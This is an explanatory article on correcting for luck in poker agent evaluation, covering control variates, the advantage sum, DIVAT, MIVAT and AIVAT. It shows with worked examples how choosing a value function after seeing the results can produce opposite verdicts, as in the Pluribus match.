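# Choosing the evaluator before the results: how heuristic value functions and estimators can decide which agent looks better

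## How luck is removed from an agent's score

Agent evaluation means using recorded results to judge how well a player performs. In games with a lot of luck, the judgement depends heavily on how the analyst corrects for that luck. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) fitted the correction to a set of 10,000 recorded poker hands and concluded from the same hands both that a player won and that the player lost.

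The method they used has been proven right on average, and researchers have relied on it in several of the best-known contests between poker programs and professional players. But it leaves one choice to the analyst, and why that choice matters is hard to see without knowing how the correction works. Below, an *agent* is any player or system being compared, whether a person, a program or a language model. An *evaluator* is everything that turns recorded results into a verdict about agents: the correction for luck, the averaging, the statistical test and, outside games, the judge and the scoring rule.

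### The arithmetic of a short match

Suppose Ann and Ben play 100 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each hand starts with two forced bets, a small blind from one player and a big blind, twice as large, from the other. Each player gets two private cards. Five public cards follow in three stages (three cards, then one, then one). Players bet before the first stage and after each one, and they can bet up to all their chips. At the end, Ann is 30 big blinds ahead.

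That comes to 0.3 big blinds a hand, or 300 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h), the usual unit of poker skill. Some papers write mbb/g, for "per game", and others use big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100), where 1 bb/100 equals 10 mbb/h. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) notes that a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/h and that professionals regard a win rate of 50 mbb/h as sizable, so Ann's 300 looks enormous.

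Ann's 100 results against Ben record only what happened. The evaluation aims to find a *target quantity*, here Ann's expected payoff against Ben, which is her average result over every possible hand, weighted by each hand's probability given the deck and how the two of them play. Nobody can list all those hands, so the analyst needs an *estimator*, a rule that computes a guess at the target quantity from the recorded results. The simplest estimator is the plain average of the 100 results. It is *unbiased*, which means that if Ann and Ben replayed the match many times without changing how they play, the averages would center on the true value. An unbiased estimator can still give a very wrong answer for any one match. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) gives a practical reason for wanting one anyway, which is that players cannot make themselves look better under an unbiased estimator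 by changing their play to suit it.

The likely error in the estimate depends on how much results vary from hand to hand. If a hand's result typically lies 10 big blinds from the average, the standard deviation is 10,000 mbb. The *standard error* of the match average is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth that is due to chance. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of hands, which here is 10,000 divided by the square root of 100, or 1,000 mbb/h. The *t-statistic* is the estimate's distance from the value under test, divided by the standard error. Ann's estimate of 300 is being tested against zero, so her t-statistic is 0.3. The *p-value* is the probability of a t-statistic at least this large if her true expected payoff were zero. Here it is about 0.38, and researchers conventionally require less than 0.05 to call a result statistically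 significant, so the match gives almost no evidence that Ann's true expected payoff is above zero.

Playing more hands helps slowly, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of their number. If Ann's true edge were 50 mbb/h, the standard error would have to fall to 25 before the expected t-statistic reached 2, which would take 160,000 hands. Burch and colleagues recall Claudico, a program that lost to four professionals in 2015 by more than 90 mbb/h over 80,000 hands. Poker players call that margin huge, and the match took each professional dozens of hours, but the result was still only borderline statistically significant.

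Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, cutting the standard deviation of a single hand to a third gives the same precision as playing nine times as many hands.

### Subtracting something whose average is known

People who run simulations have an old device for this, the *control variate*. Next to the noisy result v of each hand, the analyst records a second quantity w that tends to move with v and whose true average, ω, the analyst knows exactly. In poker, w could be a measure of how good Ann's starting cards were. Her true win rate is unknown, but anyone can work out the average quality of two cards from a shuffled deck. If her cards over the match ran better than that average, her winnings probably ran high as well, and the analyst marks them down; if her cards ran worse, the analyst marks them up. The corrected result of a hand is

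v − c(w − ω)

where the number c sets the strength of the adjustment. Since w − ω averages zero, the whole correction averages zero for any c, and the corrected results have the same expected value as the raw ones. Only their spread changes. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the corrected result is

Var(v) + c²Var(w) − 2c Cov(v, w)

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far v and w move together. The expression is smallest when c = Cov(v, w) / Var(w), and with that choice the variance becomes

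(1 − ρ²) Var(v)

where ρ is the correlation between v and w. It makes no difference whether the correlation is positive or negative, because c absorbs the sign.

The benefit of a control variate falls quickly as its correlation with the outcome weakens, so the analyst needs a quantity that tracks the outcome closely. *Variance Reduction Techniques*, the chapter on the subject in Glasserman's textbook on simulation in finance, calculates that using a control variate is equivalent to doing ten times as many runs at a correlation of 0.95, five times as many at 0.90, and only about twice as many at 0.70.

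The textbook states the method on the condition that the coefficient c, which it calls b, is fixed in advance ("for any fixed b"). In practice nobody knows the best coefficient, so analysts often estimate it from the same runs they want to correct, and the chapter notes that this introduces some bias. Szechtman (2003), in *Control Variates Techniques for Monte Carlo Simulation*, adds that the corrected results are then no longer independent of one another, which makes the ordinary confidence interval unreliable. With one coefficient and thousands of runs, these problems are slight because the estimated coefficient is close to the best one.

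### Correcting for one deal

In a card game the natural control is the deal itself. To use it, the analyst needs a *heuristic value function*, or value function for short: a rough guess at how much each situation in the game is worth to the player. Take a simplified deal in which Ann gets a strong, a middling or a weak hand, with chances of 20, 50 and 30 per cent, and suppose the analyst guesses that these are worth +3, 0 and −1 big blinds to her. Before the cards arrive, the deal is worth the average of those guesses, 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.3. The corrected score is

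raw score + average value over the possible deals − value of the deal that came

If Ann gets the strong hand and wins 4 big blinds, the analyst credits her with 4 + 0.3 − 3 = 1.3. If she gets the weak hand and loses 1, the analyst credits her with −1 + 0.3 + 1 = 0.3. The *correction term* is the amount the analyst adds to the raw score, which is −2.7 for the strong hand and +1.3 for the weak hand.

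The guesses don't have to be good. The table shows the sensible guesses next to an absurd set that gives weak hands very high values.

| Deal | Chance | Sensible guess | Correction | Absurd guess | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | +3 | −2.7 | −5 | +7 |
| Middling | 50% | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | +2 |
| Weak | 30% | −1 | +1.3 | +10 | −8 |
| Average over deals | | +0.3 | 0 | +2 | 0 |

Both columns of corrections average zero, and so would corrections calculated from any other list of guesses. If V(a) is the guessed value after deal a, and p(a) is the chance of that deal, the correction is Σp(a′)V(a′) − V(a), where the sum runs over all possible deals a′. The average of V(a) over all deals is Σp(a)V(a), which equals the first term, so the two cancel. This is true even if the guesses are wrong, as long as the chances are the true odds of the deck and the list of guesses stays the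 same whichever deal comes.

More accurate guesses reduce the spread of the corrected scores. With the sensible guesses, the analyst subtracts from Ann's score when she is lucky and adds to it when she isn't, so the corrected scores bunch together. With the absurd ones, the analyst adds 7 to her score for a strong hand and subtracts 8 for a weak one, which spreads the scores out. Her long-run average would still be correct, but it would take far more hands to estimate. In the notation of the control variate, w is the value of the deal that came, ω is the average over deals, and c is 1.

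The same step works at each later deal in the hand. When the public cards arrive, the value function can use everything that has happened so far, including the bets, because the correction averages zero from any situation the players have reached. This holds however they play, so the method can be used with human professionals, whose strategies no one can write down.

### From the advantage sum to MIVAT

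*Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, 2006) introduced the general form of this correction, called the advantage sum. One of its examples is a hand of limit hold'em, the variant in which all bets have a set size. Alice holds a pair of jacks and Bob a six and a five. The first three public cards, known as the flop, include two more sixes. Zinkevich and colleagues judge that Alice outplayed Bob, although he wins nine small bets and would look like the better player on score alone. The unlucky flop lost her the pot, but on the last round she checked and called where most players would have bet, which saved her a big bet.

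Players had tried to separate luck from skill before. In duplicate bridge, organisers have several pairs play the same cards against the same opponents and compare the scores, which cancels the luck of the opening deal. But this requires reorganising the game, and it doesn't cancel the luck of cards dealt later. People also can't reliably forget a hand in order to replay it from the other side. Poker players also like to compare a decision with the one they would have made had they seen the opponent's cards. Zinkevich and colleagues reject that comparison as biased, because any player does better in expectation when they can see the opponent's cards.

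White and Bowling, in *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, have a helpful way of writing the advantage sum. Follow the value function through a hand from start to finish and note how much it changes at each event. The changes add up, along with the starting value, to the final payoff. The ones that occur when a player acts are "skill", those that occur when chance acts are "luck", and the starting value is the worth of the player's seat at the table. So

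payoff = skill + luck + position

and the estimator is the payoff minus the luck. (Skill here includes the opponent's blunders as well as the player's own good moves.) For the estimator to be unbiased, luck has to average zero. White and Bowling guarantee this by letting the analyst choose values only for situations just after a chance event, and then defining the value just before it as the average over what could come, exactly as in Ann's deal.

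Zinkevich and colleagues prove that the advantage sum is unbiased for any value function. They also prove that if the value function equals the true expected payoff in every situation, no other unbiased estimator has a lower variance, and that a nearly correct value function gives a variance nearly as low. Conversely, they prove that any estimator that stays unbiased no matter how the unknown players behave can be written as an advantage sum with some value function. In their setting, choosing an unbiased estimator therefore means choosing a value function, and unbiasedness alone gives no reason to prefer one value function to another.

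In *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, Billings and Kan chose DIVAT, the Ignorant Value Assessment Tool. An expert wrote a simple betting policy based on the strength of each player's hand. For instance, if one player's hand is in the 70th percentile and the other's is in the 90th, the policy prescribes a bet, a raise and a call. The value of a situation is the expected result if both players followed the policy from there on. Over 70,000 hands of a program playing against itself, DIVAT lowered the standard deviation from 4.9 small bets per hand to 2.1. In a match between an expert and the same program, it lowered the standard deviation from 5.5 to 2.0. After 500 hands of that match, a test of whether the expert was better gave a p-value of 0.23 on the raw winnings and below 0.0001 on the corrected winnings.

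DIVAT relied on a policy written by someone who knew two-player limit hold'em well, and no such policy existed for no-limit or six-player poker. In 2009 White and Bowling introduced MIVAT, the Informed Value Assessment Tool, which uses the same correction for chance events but with a value function learned from records of earlier hands. MIVAT cut the standard deviation by 58 per cent in two-player limit hold'em, nearly matching the hand-made DIVAT, by 23 per cent in two-player no-limit, and by 18 per cent in six-player limit. A cut of 23 per cent makes 59 corrected hands worth about 100 raw ones, which would not have been enough to make the Claudico match conclusive.

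### AIVAT

MIVAT leaves a good deal of luck in the score because it doesn't correct for the players' own random choices. A competent poker player must bluff unpredictably, and some bluffs come at the wrong moments by chance. When a player is a program, its makers know exactly how likely it is to bluff in each situation, so AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, can correct for its choices in the same way as for cards. At each decision of a player with a known strategy, the analyst adds the average value over the actions the strategy might have chosen and subtracts the value after the action it did choose. The analyst makes no correction for a player whose strategy is unknown, because there are no known probabilities to average over.

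*Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling*, published by Bowling, Johanson and colleagues in 2008, describes a further way to reduce luck, which later papers call "imaginary observations". Suppose a program holds two queens and a human opponent calls its bet. Because the human could not see the queens, they would have called with the same probability if the program had held two fours and bet the same way. One recorded hand therefore gives information about many hands that nobody played, one for each pair of private cards the program might have held. The analyst can score all of these hands and average the scores, weighting each by how likely the program was to hold those cards and bet that way. The human's probabilities are the same in all these hands, so they cancel out of the average and the analyst does not need to know them.

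AIVAT puts the pieces together. For a finished hand z,

AIVAT(z) = Σπ(z′)v(z′) / Σπ(z′) + Σk(z)

The fraction is the base value. Its sums run over every finished hand z′ that the opponent could not have told apart from z, where v(z′) is the payoff in that hand and π(z′) is the probability that chance and the players with known strategies contribute to reaching it. The last sum adds the correction terms k, one for each chance event and each decision by a player whose strategy is known. Each k is the average value before the event or decision minus the value after it, and both are averaged over the private cards that the known player could have held. When the analyst knows only the probabilities of chance events, and no player's strategy, AIVAT reduces to MIVAT.

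The proof that AIVAT is unbiased follows the one for a single deal. Burch and colleagues write the expected value of one correction term as the difference between two sums over the available actions, with each action weighted by its true probability. The two sums are equal, so the term's expected value is zero. This holds for every correction term, so the expected value of their total is also zero. Since the base value is unbiased on its own, AIVAT is unbiased too.

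Burch and colleagues tested the method in two games. Leduc hold'em is a small poker game made for research, with one private card per player and a single public card. No-limit hold'em is far too large to solve, and they took their value function from a drastically simplified version in which most card situations are indistinguishable. In both tests the agent played against a copy of itself, so its true expected payoff was exactly zero. The table gives the standard deviation of a single hand in chips. The big blind in the hold'em test was 2 chips, according to an earlier version of the paper by Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017).

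| Estimator | Leduc hold'em | No-limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chips | 3.513 | 25.962 |
| MIVAT | 2.327 | 21.293 |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 1.928 | 16.073 |
| AIVAT, one strategy known | 0.00643 | 8.095 |
| AIVAT, both strategies known | 0.00377 | not computed |

In Leduc, almost no luck remains in the score. This is the best possible case, because the value function came from the strategies that were playing, so the analyst had almost nothing to guess. The hold'em column is closer to real use. There the standard deviation falls from 25.962 to 8.095, a factor of 3.2. The number of hands needed falls by the square of that factor, or about ten times. A simple control variate would need a correlation of 0.95 with the outcome to do as well.

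Burch and colleagues also tested AIVAT with a value function that fit the players badly. They kept the Leduc value function but replaced one of the players with an agent that calls or raises at random. The raw standard deviation was 5.761. AIVAT reduced it to 1.437 when given only the good player's strategy, and to 1.782 when given both strategies. The second result is slightly worse, presumably because the extra corrections relied on values that assumed a sensible opponent. The poor value function made the estimates noisier but did not bias them. The good player's true expected payoff was 0.694 chips a hand. Over 100,000 games, the raw average was 0.717 and the two AIVAT averages were 0.691 and 0.687, all within one and a half standard errors of the true value.

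### What the correction does to real scores

AIVAT is best known for its use in a late 2016 match between DeepStack, a poker program, and 33 professionals from 17 countries. Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/h in raw chips (95 per cent confidence interval). The AIVAT estimate was 486 ± 40. Both estimates had DeepStack winning, but the t-statistic rose from a little over 4 to more than 20. Burch and colleagues report that the standard deviation fell by 85 per cent, which corresponds to needing 44 times fewer hands for the same precision. (The two confidence intervals imply about 30 times fewer.) They credit the improvement over their earlier 68 per cent reduction to DeepStack's own value function, a neural network that estimates the value of a hand much more accurately, though the players and stakes also differed.

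The correction could change the sign of DeepStack's result against an individual opponent. Against Dmitry Lesnoy, DeepStack lost 87 ± 753 mbb/h in chips but won 411 ± 138 mbb/h after correction. Against Martin Sturc, it lost 515 mbb/h in chips and won 70 after correction, though the corrected result was still too close to zero to show which player was better.

Correcting for luck turned a loss into a win for Pluribus, a program that played 10,000 hands of six-handed poker against professionals. Kim and Sandholm list its raw result as a loss of 70 mbb/h with a standard error of 88. Brown and Sandholm, who built Pluribus, had used AIVAT to report a win of 48 with a standard error of 25, and they based their claim of superhuman play on that number. The two results are consistent because the raw one is so imprecise that a true value of +48 lies only 1.3 standard errors away from it. The corrected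 result has a t-statistic of 1.9 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.03, which is real evidence but not strong enough to make the choice of evaluator unimportant. Without the program's strategies, which are not public, the correction reduces the standard error far less. When Kim and Sandholm applied White and Bowling's version of MIVAT to the same hands, the standard error fell only from 88 to 85.

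Language models now get the same treatment. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had each of a number of models play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a strong commercial poker program, and they publish the pieces of the AIVAT score separately. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, finished 29.05 bb/100 ahead in chips, about 290 mbb/h, which would be a crushing victory over one of the best poker programs in existence. Averaging over the private cards that GTO Wizard AI could have held lowers the figure to 5.52. The model's luck with the cards was worth 9.59, and its luck with the program's random choices another 13.77. Subtracting both gives

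5.52 − 9.59 − 13.77 = −17.84 bb/100

with a standard error of 3.71. The apparent winner had been losing heavily, and the largest single piece of its luck was of the kind that MIVAT cannot touch. Claude Opus 4.6 made the same journey, from 20.94 ahead to 20.35 behind.

The correction reduces the number of hands an evaluation needs, by an amount that varies from one use to the next. Provost and colleagues put the reduction at a factor of ten. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models through the same service, treats 5,000 corrected hands as equal to about 150,000 raw ones, a thirtyfold reduction. The reduction depends on how well the value function suits the agents at the table, so neither figure necessarily applies to a new match.

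The value function can also be simple. DeepStack played 28 knockout matches, each lasting until one side had all the chips, winning 14 and losing 14. The raw estimate of its chance of winning a match was 0.5, give or take 0.2. For AIVAT's correction terms, Burch and colleagues used only each player's share of the chips as a guess at the probability of winning, and the resulting estimate was 0.59, give or take 0.018. They note that any other formula would also have kept the estimate unbiased.

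AIVAT's corrections use "an arbitrary fixed value function", so an analyst can choose any function but must fix it before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm observe that the literature offers very little guidance on how to choose one. In the DeepStack match, the value function was fixed in advance because the researchers had trained the network on randomly generated poker situations before any of the professionals played a hand.

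## Why an unbiased estimator stops being unbiased when it is chosen after the results

If the DeepStack researchers had trained their value function on the professionals' hands and then used it to score those same hands, the proof that AIVAT is unbiased would not have applied to their estimate, even though the formulas would have been the same.

The proof that the estimator is unbiased assumes that the analyst chose the value function before seeing the results. Zinkevich and colleagues begin their theorem with "For any V", where V is the value function, and White and Bowling write that they are "unconstrained in our choice of value function". Both statements are correct, but a reader could take them to mean that an analyst can choose a value function to suit the results and still have an unbiased estimate.

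### The order of the choices

The proof assumes that the analyst picks a value function before the cards are dealt and doesn't change it afterward. Under that assumption, the corrected score is right on average whichever value function the analyst picks.

Write D for the results of a whole match, S(V, D) for the average corrected score when the analyst applies value function V to those results, and μ for the target quantity. The theorem is

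for every V, E[S(V, D)] = μ

where E is the average over all the matches that could have happened, with the same V in each. An analyst who chooses after the match uses a value function that depends on D. Call it V_D. For that analyst's estimate to be unbiased, a different statement would have to be true:

E[S(V_D, D)] = μ

The theorem does not imply that an estimator chosen after the results is unbiased, because it assumes V is fixed while D varies, and here V changes with D. Similarly, a roulette bet placed before the spin loses money on average whatever the number, but a player who could bet after the ball had landed would win every time.

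Ann's strong, middling and weak deals can put a size on the effect. The sensible guesses gave corrections of −2.7, +0.3 and +1.3 big blinds, and the absurd guesses gave +7, +2 and −8. Each set averages zero. Now let the analyst see the deal first and use whichever set favours Ann. The analyst takes +7 for a strong hand, +2 for a middling one and +1.3 for a weak one, and the average correction becomes

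0.2 × 7 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1.3 = 2.79

Ann gains 2,790 mbb/h without playing any better. If the analyst takes the less favourable set each time, Ann loses the same amount. The two sums in the proof for a single deal no longer cancel, because the list of guesses now changes with the deal.

Smith (2017) notes in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* that traditional statistical theory as a whole makes the same assumption, that researchers select their analysis independently of the data. Luck correction requires slightly less than choosing everything before the match. Li, Chen and Huang (2026) prove in *AV-AIVAT* that the value function for a hand may use earlier hands, provided it does not use that hand itself.

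### One free number

The harm a late choice can do depends on how much freedom the analyst has. Suppose Ann plays ten hands of a toy game in which a fair coin flip decides whether each deal is high or low. She wins three of her six high deals and two of her four low deals, and loses the rest. A win scores +1 and a loss −1, so her raw average is zero. The analyst values a high deal at θ and a low deal at −θ, and may choose any number for θ.

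Before the coin lands, the deal is worth the average of θ and −θ, which is zero. The correction is therefore −θ for each high deal and +θ for each low one, and the adjusted mean is

(6 × (−θ) + 4 × θ) / 10 = −0.2θ

Ann wins 1 a hand with θ = −5 and loses 1 a hand with θ = 5. No deal can be worth 5 in a game with a stake of 1, but the theorem holds even for unrealistic values, and a θ of 1 or −1 would also determine the sign of her result.

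The analyst still can't make the result look significant. Subtracting θ from some scores and adding it to others spreads them out, so the standard error grows along with the mean. It equals √((1 + 0.96θ²)/9), which gives

t = −0.6θ / √(1 + 0.96θ²)

At θ = −5 the t-statistic is 0.6. However large the analyst makes θ, the t-statistic never exceeds 0.6/√0.96, or about 0.61. For very large values, the wins and losses hardly matter and the test becomes a test of whether the coin is fair, and six heads in ten tosses is no evidence that it is unfair.

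The same reasoning works for any number of possible deals. Let p(a) be the true chance of deal a and f(a) the share of hands on which it actually came. The average correction over the match is then

Σ (p(a) − f(a)) V(a)

In any match, some deals come up slightly more often than expected and others less often. If the analyst fixes V beforehand, these differences average out over possible matches. An analyst who has already seen them can raise the mean by giving high values to the deals that came up too rarely and low values to those that came up too often, or lower it by doing the reverse.

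With more free numbers, the analyst has more of these accidental differences to exploit. Suppose two equal players play a long match, and the analyst has m separate corrections (one for the starting cards, one for the flop and so on), none of which duplicates another. If the analyst sets the strength of each to push the t-statistic as far from zero as possible, the largest squared t-statistic they can reach follows a chi-squared distribution with m + 1 degrees of freedom. This result comes from Harold Hotelling's extension of the t-test to several variables. The table shows how often the analyst could pass 1.96, the usual threshold for a two-sided test at 5 per cent.

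| Free numbers tuned to the t-statistic | Chance of a "significant" difference between equal players |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 97% |

An analyst who fitted only ten numbers to the t-statistic would produce a false winner nearly every time. Fitting the same ten numbers to reduce the variance over thousands of hands, as in an ordinary control variate, does little damage because that fit does not favour either player.

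### More free numbers than hands

Suppose the analyst can now set a separate value for every deal. Ann plays four hands of a game with 100 equally likely deals. She gets four different deals and scores +3, −1, −4 and +2, which again averages zero.

Suppose the analyst wants to make Ann look like a big winner. The analyst assigns a value of 0 to each of the 96 deals that did not occur, and assigns each of the four that did a value equal to its payoff minus 5.2083. The four payoffs sum to zero, so the average value over all 100 deals is −4 × 5.2083 / 100 = −0.2083. The first hand has a value of 3 − 5.2083 = −2.2083. Its correction is the average minus that value, −0.2083 + 2.2083 = +2, so its adjusted score is 3 + 2 = 5. To make Ann look like a big loser, the analyst adds 5.2083 to each payoff instead of subtracting it.

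| Payoff | Value, to show a win | Correction | Score | Value, to show a loss | Correction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −2.2083 | +2 | +5 | 8.2083 | −8 | −5 |
| −1 | −6.2083 | +6 | +5 | 4.2083 | −4 | −5 |
| −4 | −9.2083 | +9 | +5 | 1.2083 | −1 | −5 |
| +2 | −3.2083 | +3 | +5 | 7.2083 | −7 | −5 |

All four scores are identical in each case, so the sample variance and standard error are both zero. Taken literally, this means Ann certainly won the four hands in one case and certainly lost the same hands in the other. The t-statistic can't be computed because it would require dividing by zero.

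If the analyst subtracts an amount d from each payoff, every score is 0.96d, so setting d to 5.2083 (5 divided by 0.96) makes every score +5. Any other d would also give four identical scores, so an analyst who only wanted to minimize the sample variance would have no reason to prefer a verdict of +5 to one of −5 or +5,000.

Both value functions are nevertheless unbiased if the analyst keeps them for new hands. Under the one that made Ann a winner, each of the 96 deals valued at 0 has a correction of −0.2083, and the other four have corrections of +2, +6, +9 and +3. The average over a fresh deal is

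0.96 × (−0.2083) + 0.01 × (2 + 6 + 9 + 3) = −0.2 + 0.2 = 0

Under the value function that made Ann a loser, the corrections are +0.2083 for the 96 deals and −8, −4, −1 and −7 for the others, which average 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. A new match of four hands has an 85 per cent chance of including none of the original four deals, in which case the correction shifts Ann's average by only 0.2083. All four would come up again in only about one match in four million. A fixed value function can therefore give a wildly wrong answer, but the theorem limits how often this happens, whereas an analyst who builds the function after the match gets the wrong answer every time.

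Announcing the method in advance would not help. Before the match, an analyst could publish a recipe that assigns a value of zero to each deal that doesn't come up and, to each deal that does, its payoff minus a constant chosen to make every score 5. The recipe would then give Ann +5 in every match with four different deals, which is 94 per cent of matches, however well or badly she played. The value function has to be independent of the hand it scores, and a recipe that uses the hand's result produces a different value function for each result.

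### How any set of scores becomes reachable

Real poker hands contain many chance events, but the arithmetic is no harder. Kim and Sandholm rewrite the AIVAT score of a finished hand z as

score(z) = b(z) + Σ c(z, h) V(h)

Here b(z) is the base value, and the sum runs over the situations h that occurred in the hand or could have occurred in their place. The coefficients c depend only on the recorded hand and the known probabilities. In the game with 100 deals, the coefficient is −0.99 for the deal that occurred and +0.01 for each of the other 99.

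The score is therefore linear in the values, meaning that the analyst only ever multiplies them by known numbers and adds the results. A match of T hands gives T linear equations. The analyst can write down any T scores, treat the values as unknowns, and solve. A solution exists for every possible list of scores if the hands' coefficients are linearly independent, which means that no hand's row of coefficients is a sum of multiples of the other rows. That requires at least as many free values as hands. (The game with 100 deals requires one more, because raising all the values by the same amount leaves every correction unchanged.)

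This also explains why the ten-hand game was much harder to manipulate. It has two values, and only their difference matters, so the analyst can adjust just one number to change ten scores. Two hands with the same deal have identical coefficients, so no choice of values can change the gap between their scores.

Once two poker players have their private cards, the flop alone can come in 17,296 ways, and each can follow many different sequences of bets. A value function with a separate entry for each situation can therefore have more free values than any match has hands. Kim and Sandholm allowed this much freedom when they fitted value functions to 10,000 recorded hands. White and Bowling's value function for two-player games had far fewer free values, since they built it from seven basic features of a situation, such as a player's hand strength multiplied by the pot size, and products of those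 features.

### Picking the best of several evaluators

Few analysts are likely to solve equations for the verdict they want. It is easier to take several existing evaluators, run them all, and report the one with the most favourable result. Suppose two agents are equally good and the analyst runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly declaring a difference. The chance that at least one of them does so is

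1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Five tests would give 23 per cent.

These figures overstate the problem for evaluators of a single match, because they all use the same hands and so their errors tend to be correlated. If the evaluators were identical, running 20 of them would be no worse than running one. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated an intermediate case. An experimenter measures two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5, tests each of them and their average, and claims success if any of the three tests is significant. The simulated false positive rate was 9.5 per cent, which is lower than the 14 per cent expected from three independent tests but still nearly double the nominal 5 per cent.

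Selection also inflates the size of the reported win. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, consider an analyst who has m estimates and reports one of them after seeing the data. Each estimate may be unbiased on its own while the reported one is not. They prove that the average error of the reported estimate is at most

σ√(2I)

where σ measures the spread of each estimate (for normally distributed estimates, the standard error) and I is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, a measure of how strongly the analyst's choice depends on the noise in them. If the analyst chose before seeing the data, I is zero and there is no bias. If the analyst picks the highest of m independent estimates of the same quantity, I is the natural logarithm of m.

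For 20 independent evaluators with a standard error of 25 mbb/h each, the bound is 61 mbb/h. The actual average error of the highest estimate is about 47 mbb/h, close to what professionals regard as a sizable win rate. If an analyst instead reported one of the top five at random, the choice would depend less on the noise, and the bound would fall to 42 mbb/h.

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named a similar effect in decision analysis. When people choose the option with the highest estimated value, it tends to turn out worse than estimated. If three options are all truly worth zero and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Choosing the option with the highest estimate can still be the right decision, but Gelman (2026) points out in a blog post, also titled *The optimizer's curse*,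 that it is a mistake to believe the naive estimate of its value.

A developer who tests 20 versions of a program can defend keeping the highest scorer, because a high score is some evidence that a version is good. That defence doesn't apply to an analyst who tests one program with 20 unbiased evaluators and keeps the highest estimate. All 20 evaluators estimate the same quantity, so their estimates differ only because of noise, and the highest is the one with the largest error in the program's favour.

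### Deliberate and accidental selection

Kim and Sandholm point out that an adversary who controls the value function and knows the results can lead an evaluator to a false or contradictory conclusion. They know of no published use of AIVAT in which this happened, and they regard the published evaluation of Pluribus as correct. Anyone who could inspect the value function could see a crude manipulation. In the four-hand example, the deal on which Ann lost 4 gets a value of −9.2083, while 96 other deals get exactly 0.

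Honest analysts can go wrong by trying several evaluators and keeping one. Simmons and colleagues call the choices open to them "researcher degrees of freedom". They argue that researchers who want a significant result, and face decisions with no clearly right answer, easily persuade themselves that the option which gives one is the proper one. They found that about 30 psychology articles on reaction times used different rules for discarding responses as "too fast". Some discarded the fastest 2.5 per cent, others discarded responses more than two standard deviations from the mean, and others discarded those under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Each rule is defensible, so a researcher could justify whichever one gave a significant result.

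To show how far this can go, Simmons and colleagues ran a real experiment with 20 students. They reported that, after adjusting for the age of each student's father, students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than those who heard another song (p = 0.04). They also simulated a researcher with four common freedoms: choosing between two outcome measures, adding participants, controlling for gender, and dropping one of three experimental conditions. The false-positive rate was between 7.7 and 12.6 per cent when the researcher used one of these freedoms, and 60.7 per cent when the researcher used all four.

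An analyst can lose the guarantee even when running only one analysis. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) write T(y; φ) for a test on data y, where φ stands for all the analyst's choices. The usual theory applies if the analyst fixes φ before seeing the data. Someone who fishes for results computes many versions of the test and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead compute a single test, T(y; φ(y)), but would have computed a different one if the data had been different. In one of their examples, a researcher expects the wording of a mathematics test to affect Democrats and Republicans differently. An effect only among men or only among women would fit the theory, so the researcher can test just the one the data suggest.

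Suppose an analyst reports a poker program's raw average when it wins on chips, but suspects bad luck when it loses and reports a luck-corrected average instead. Suppose also that the two players are equal, the raw average has a standard error of 100 mbb/h, the corrected one has a standard error of 30, and the luck that the correction removes is unrelated to the error that remains. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the reported win rate averages about +36 mbb/h in the program's favour. A one-sided test at 5 per cent would wrongly declare the program better in only about 6 per cent of matches, so in this case the choice distorts the reported margin much more than the significance test.

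Researchers usually reply to this criticism that they looked at the data, saw which analysis was appropriate, and ran only that one. Gelman and Loken accept that it seems unfair to fault them for what they would have done with other data, but answer that a p-value depends on data that did not occur, so anyone who relies on one has to consider how they would have analysed those data. Unbiasedness likewise describes an average over all the matches that could have been played. Two analysts who apply the same value function to the same hands will report the same number, but the unbiasedness theorem applies only if the analyst chose the function before seeing the results.

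## One set of poker hands, opposite conclusions

In 2019 the six-player poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals, and its makers released the records. Kim and Sandholm used these hands to test how much an analyst could change the conclusion by writing the value function after the match. For each of the 14 players, they calculated both a win and a loss with very high statistical significance, depending on the value function.

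### The Pluribus match

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes the match. (Sandholm co-wrote both papers.) Thirteen professionals, each with more than a million dollars in poker winnings, shared the five human seats over 12 days, and Pluribus took the sixth. Who played each day depended on availability, and the researchers assigned seats at random. The professionals knew one another only by alias, but the aliases never changed, so they could still study an opponent's habits. Every player started every hand with 100 big blinds, which lets an analyst treat each hand as a separate sample.

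The researchers wanted the professionals to play as they would for their own money, but had guaranteed that nobody would lose any. They paid each professional 1 + 0.005X dollars per hand, where X was the player's luck-corrected win rate in mbb/h, limited to between −120 and +120, so a hand earned between $0.40 and $1.60. For the busiest professional, who played 9,121 hands, the difference between the lowest and highest rates was almost $11,000. The evaluator thus determined the professionals' pay as well as the verdict on Pluribus. They did not learn their corrected win rates until the match was over.

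The players played 13 more hands than the planned 10,000. Brown and Sandholm excluded the extra hands, although including them would have raised Pluribus's corrected win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/h.

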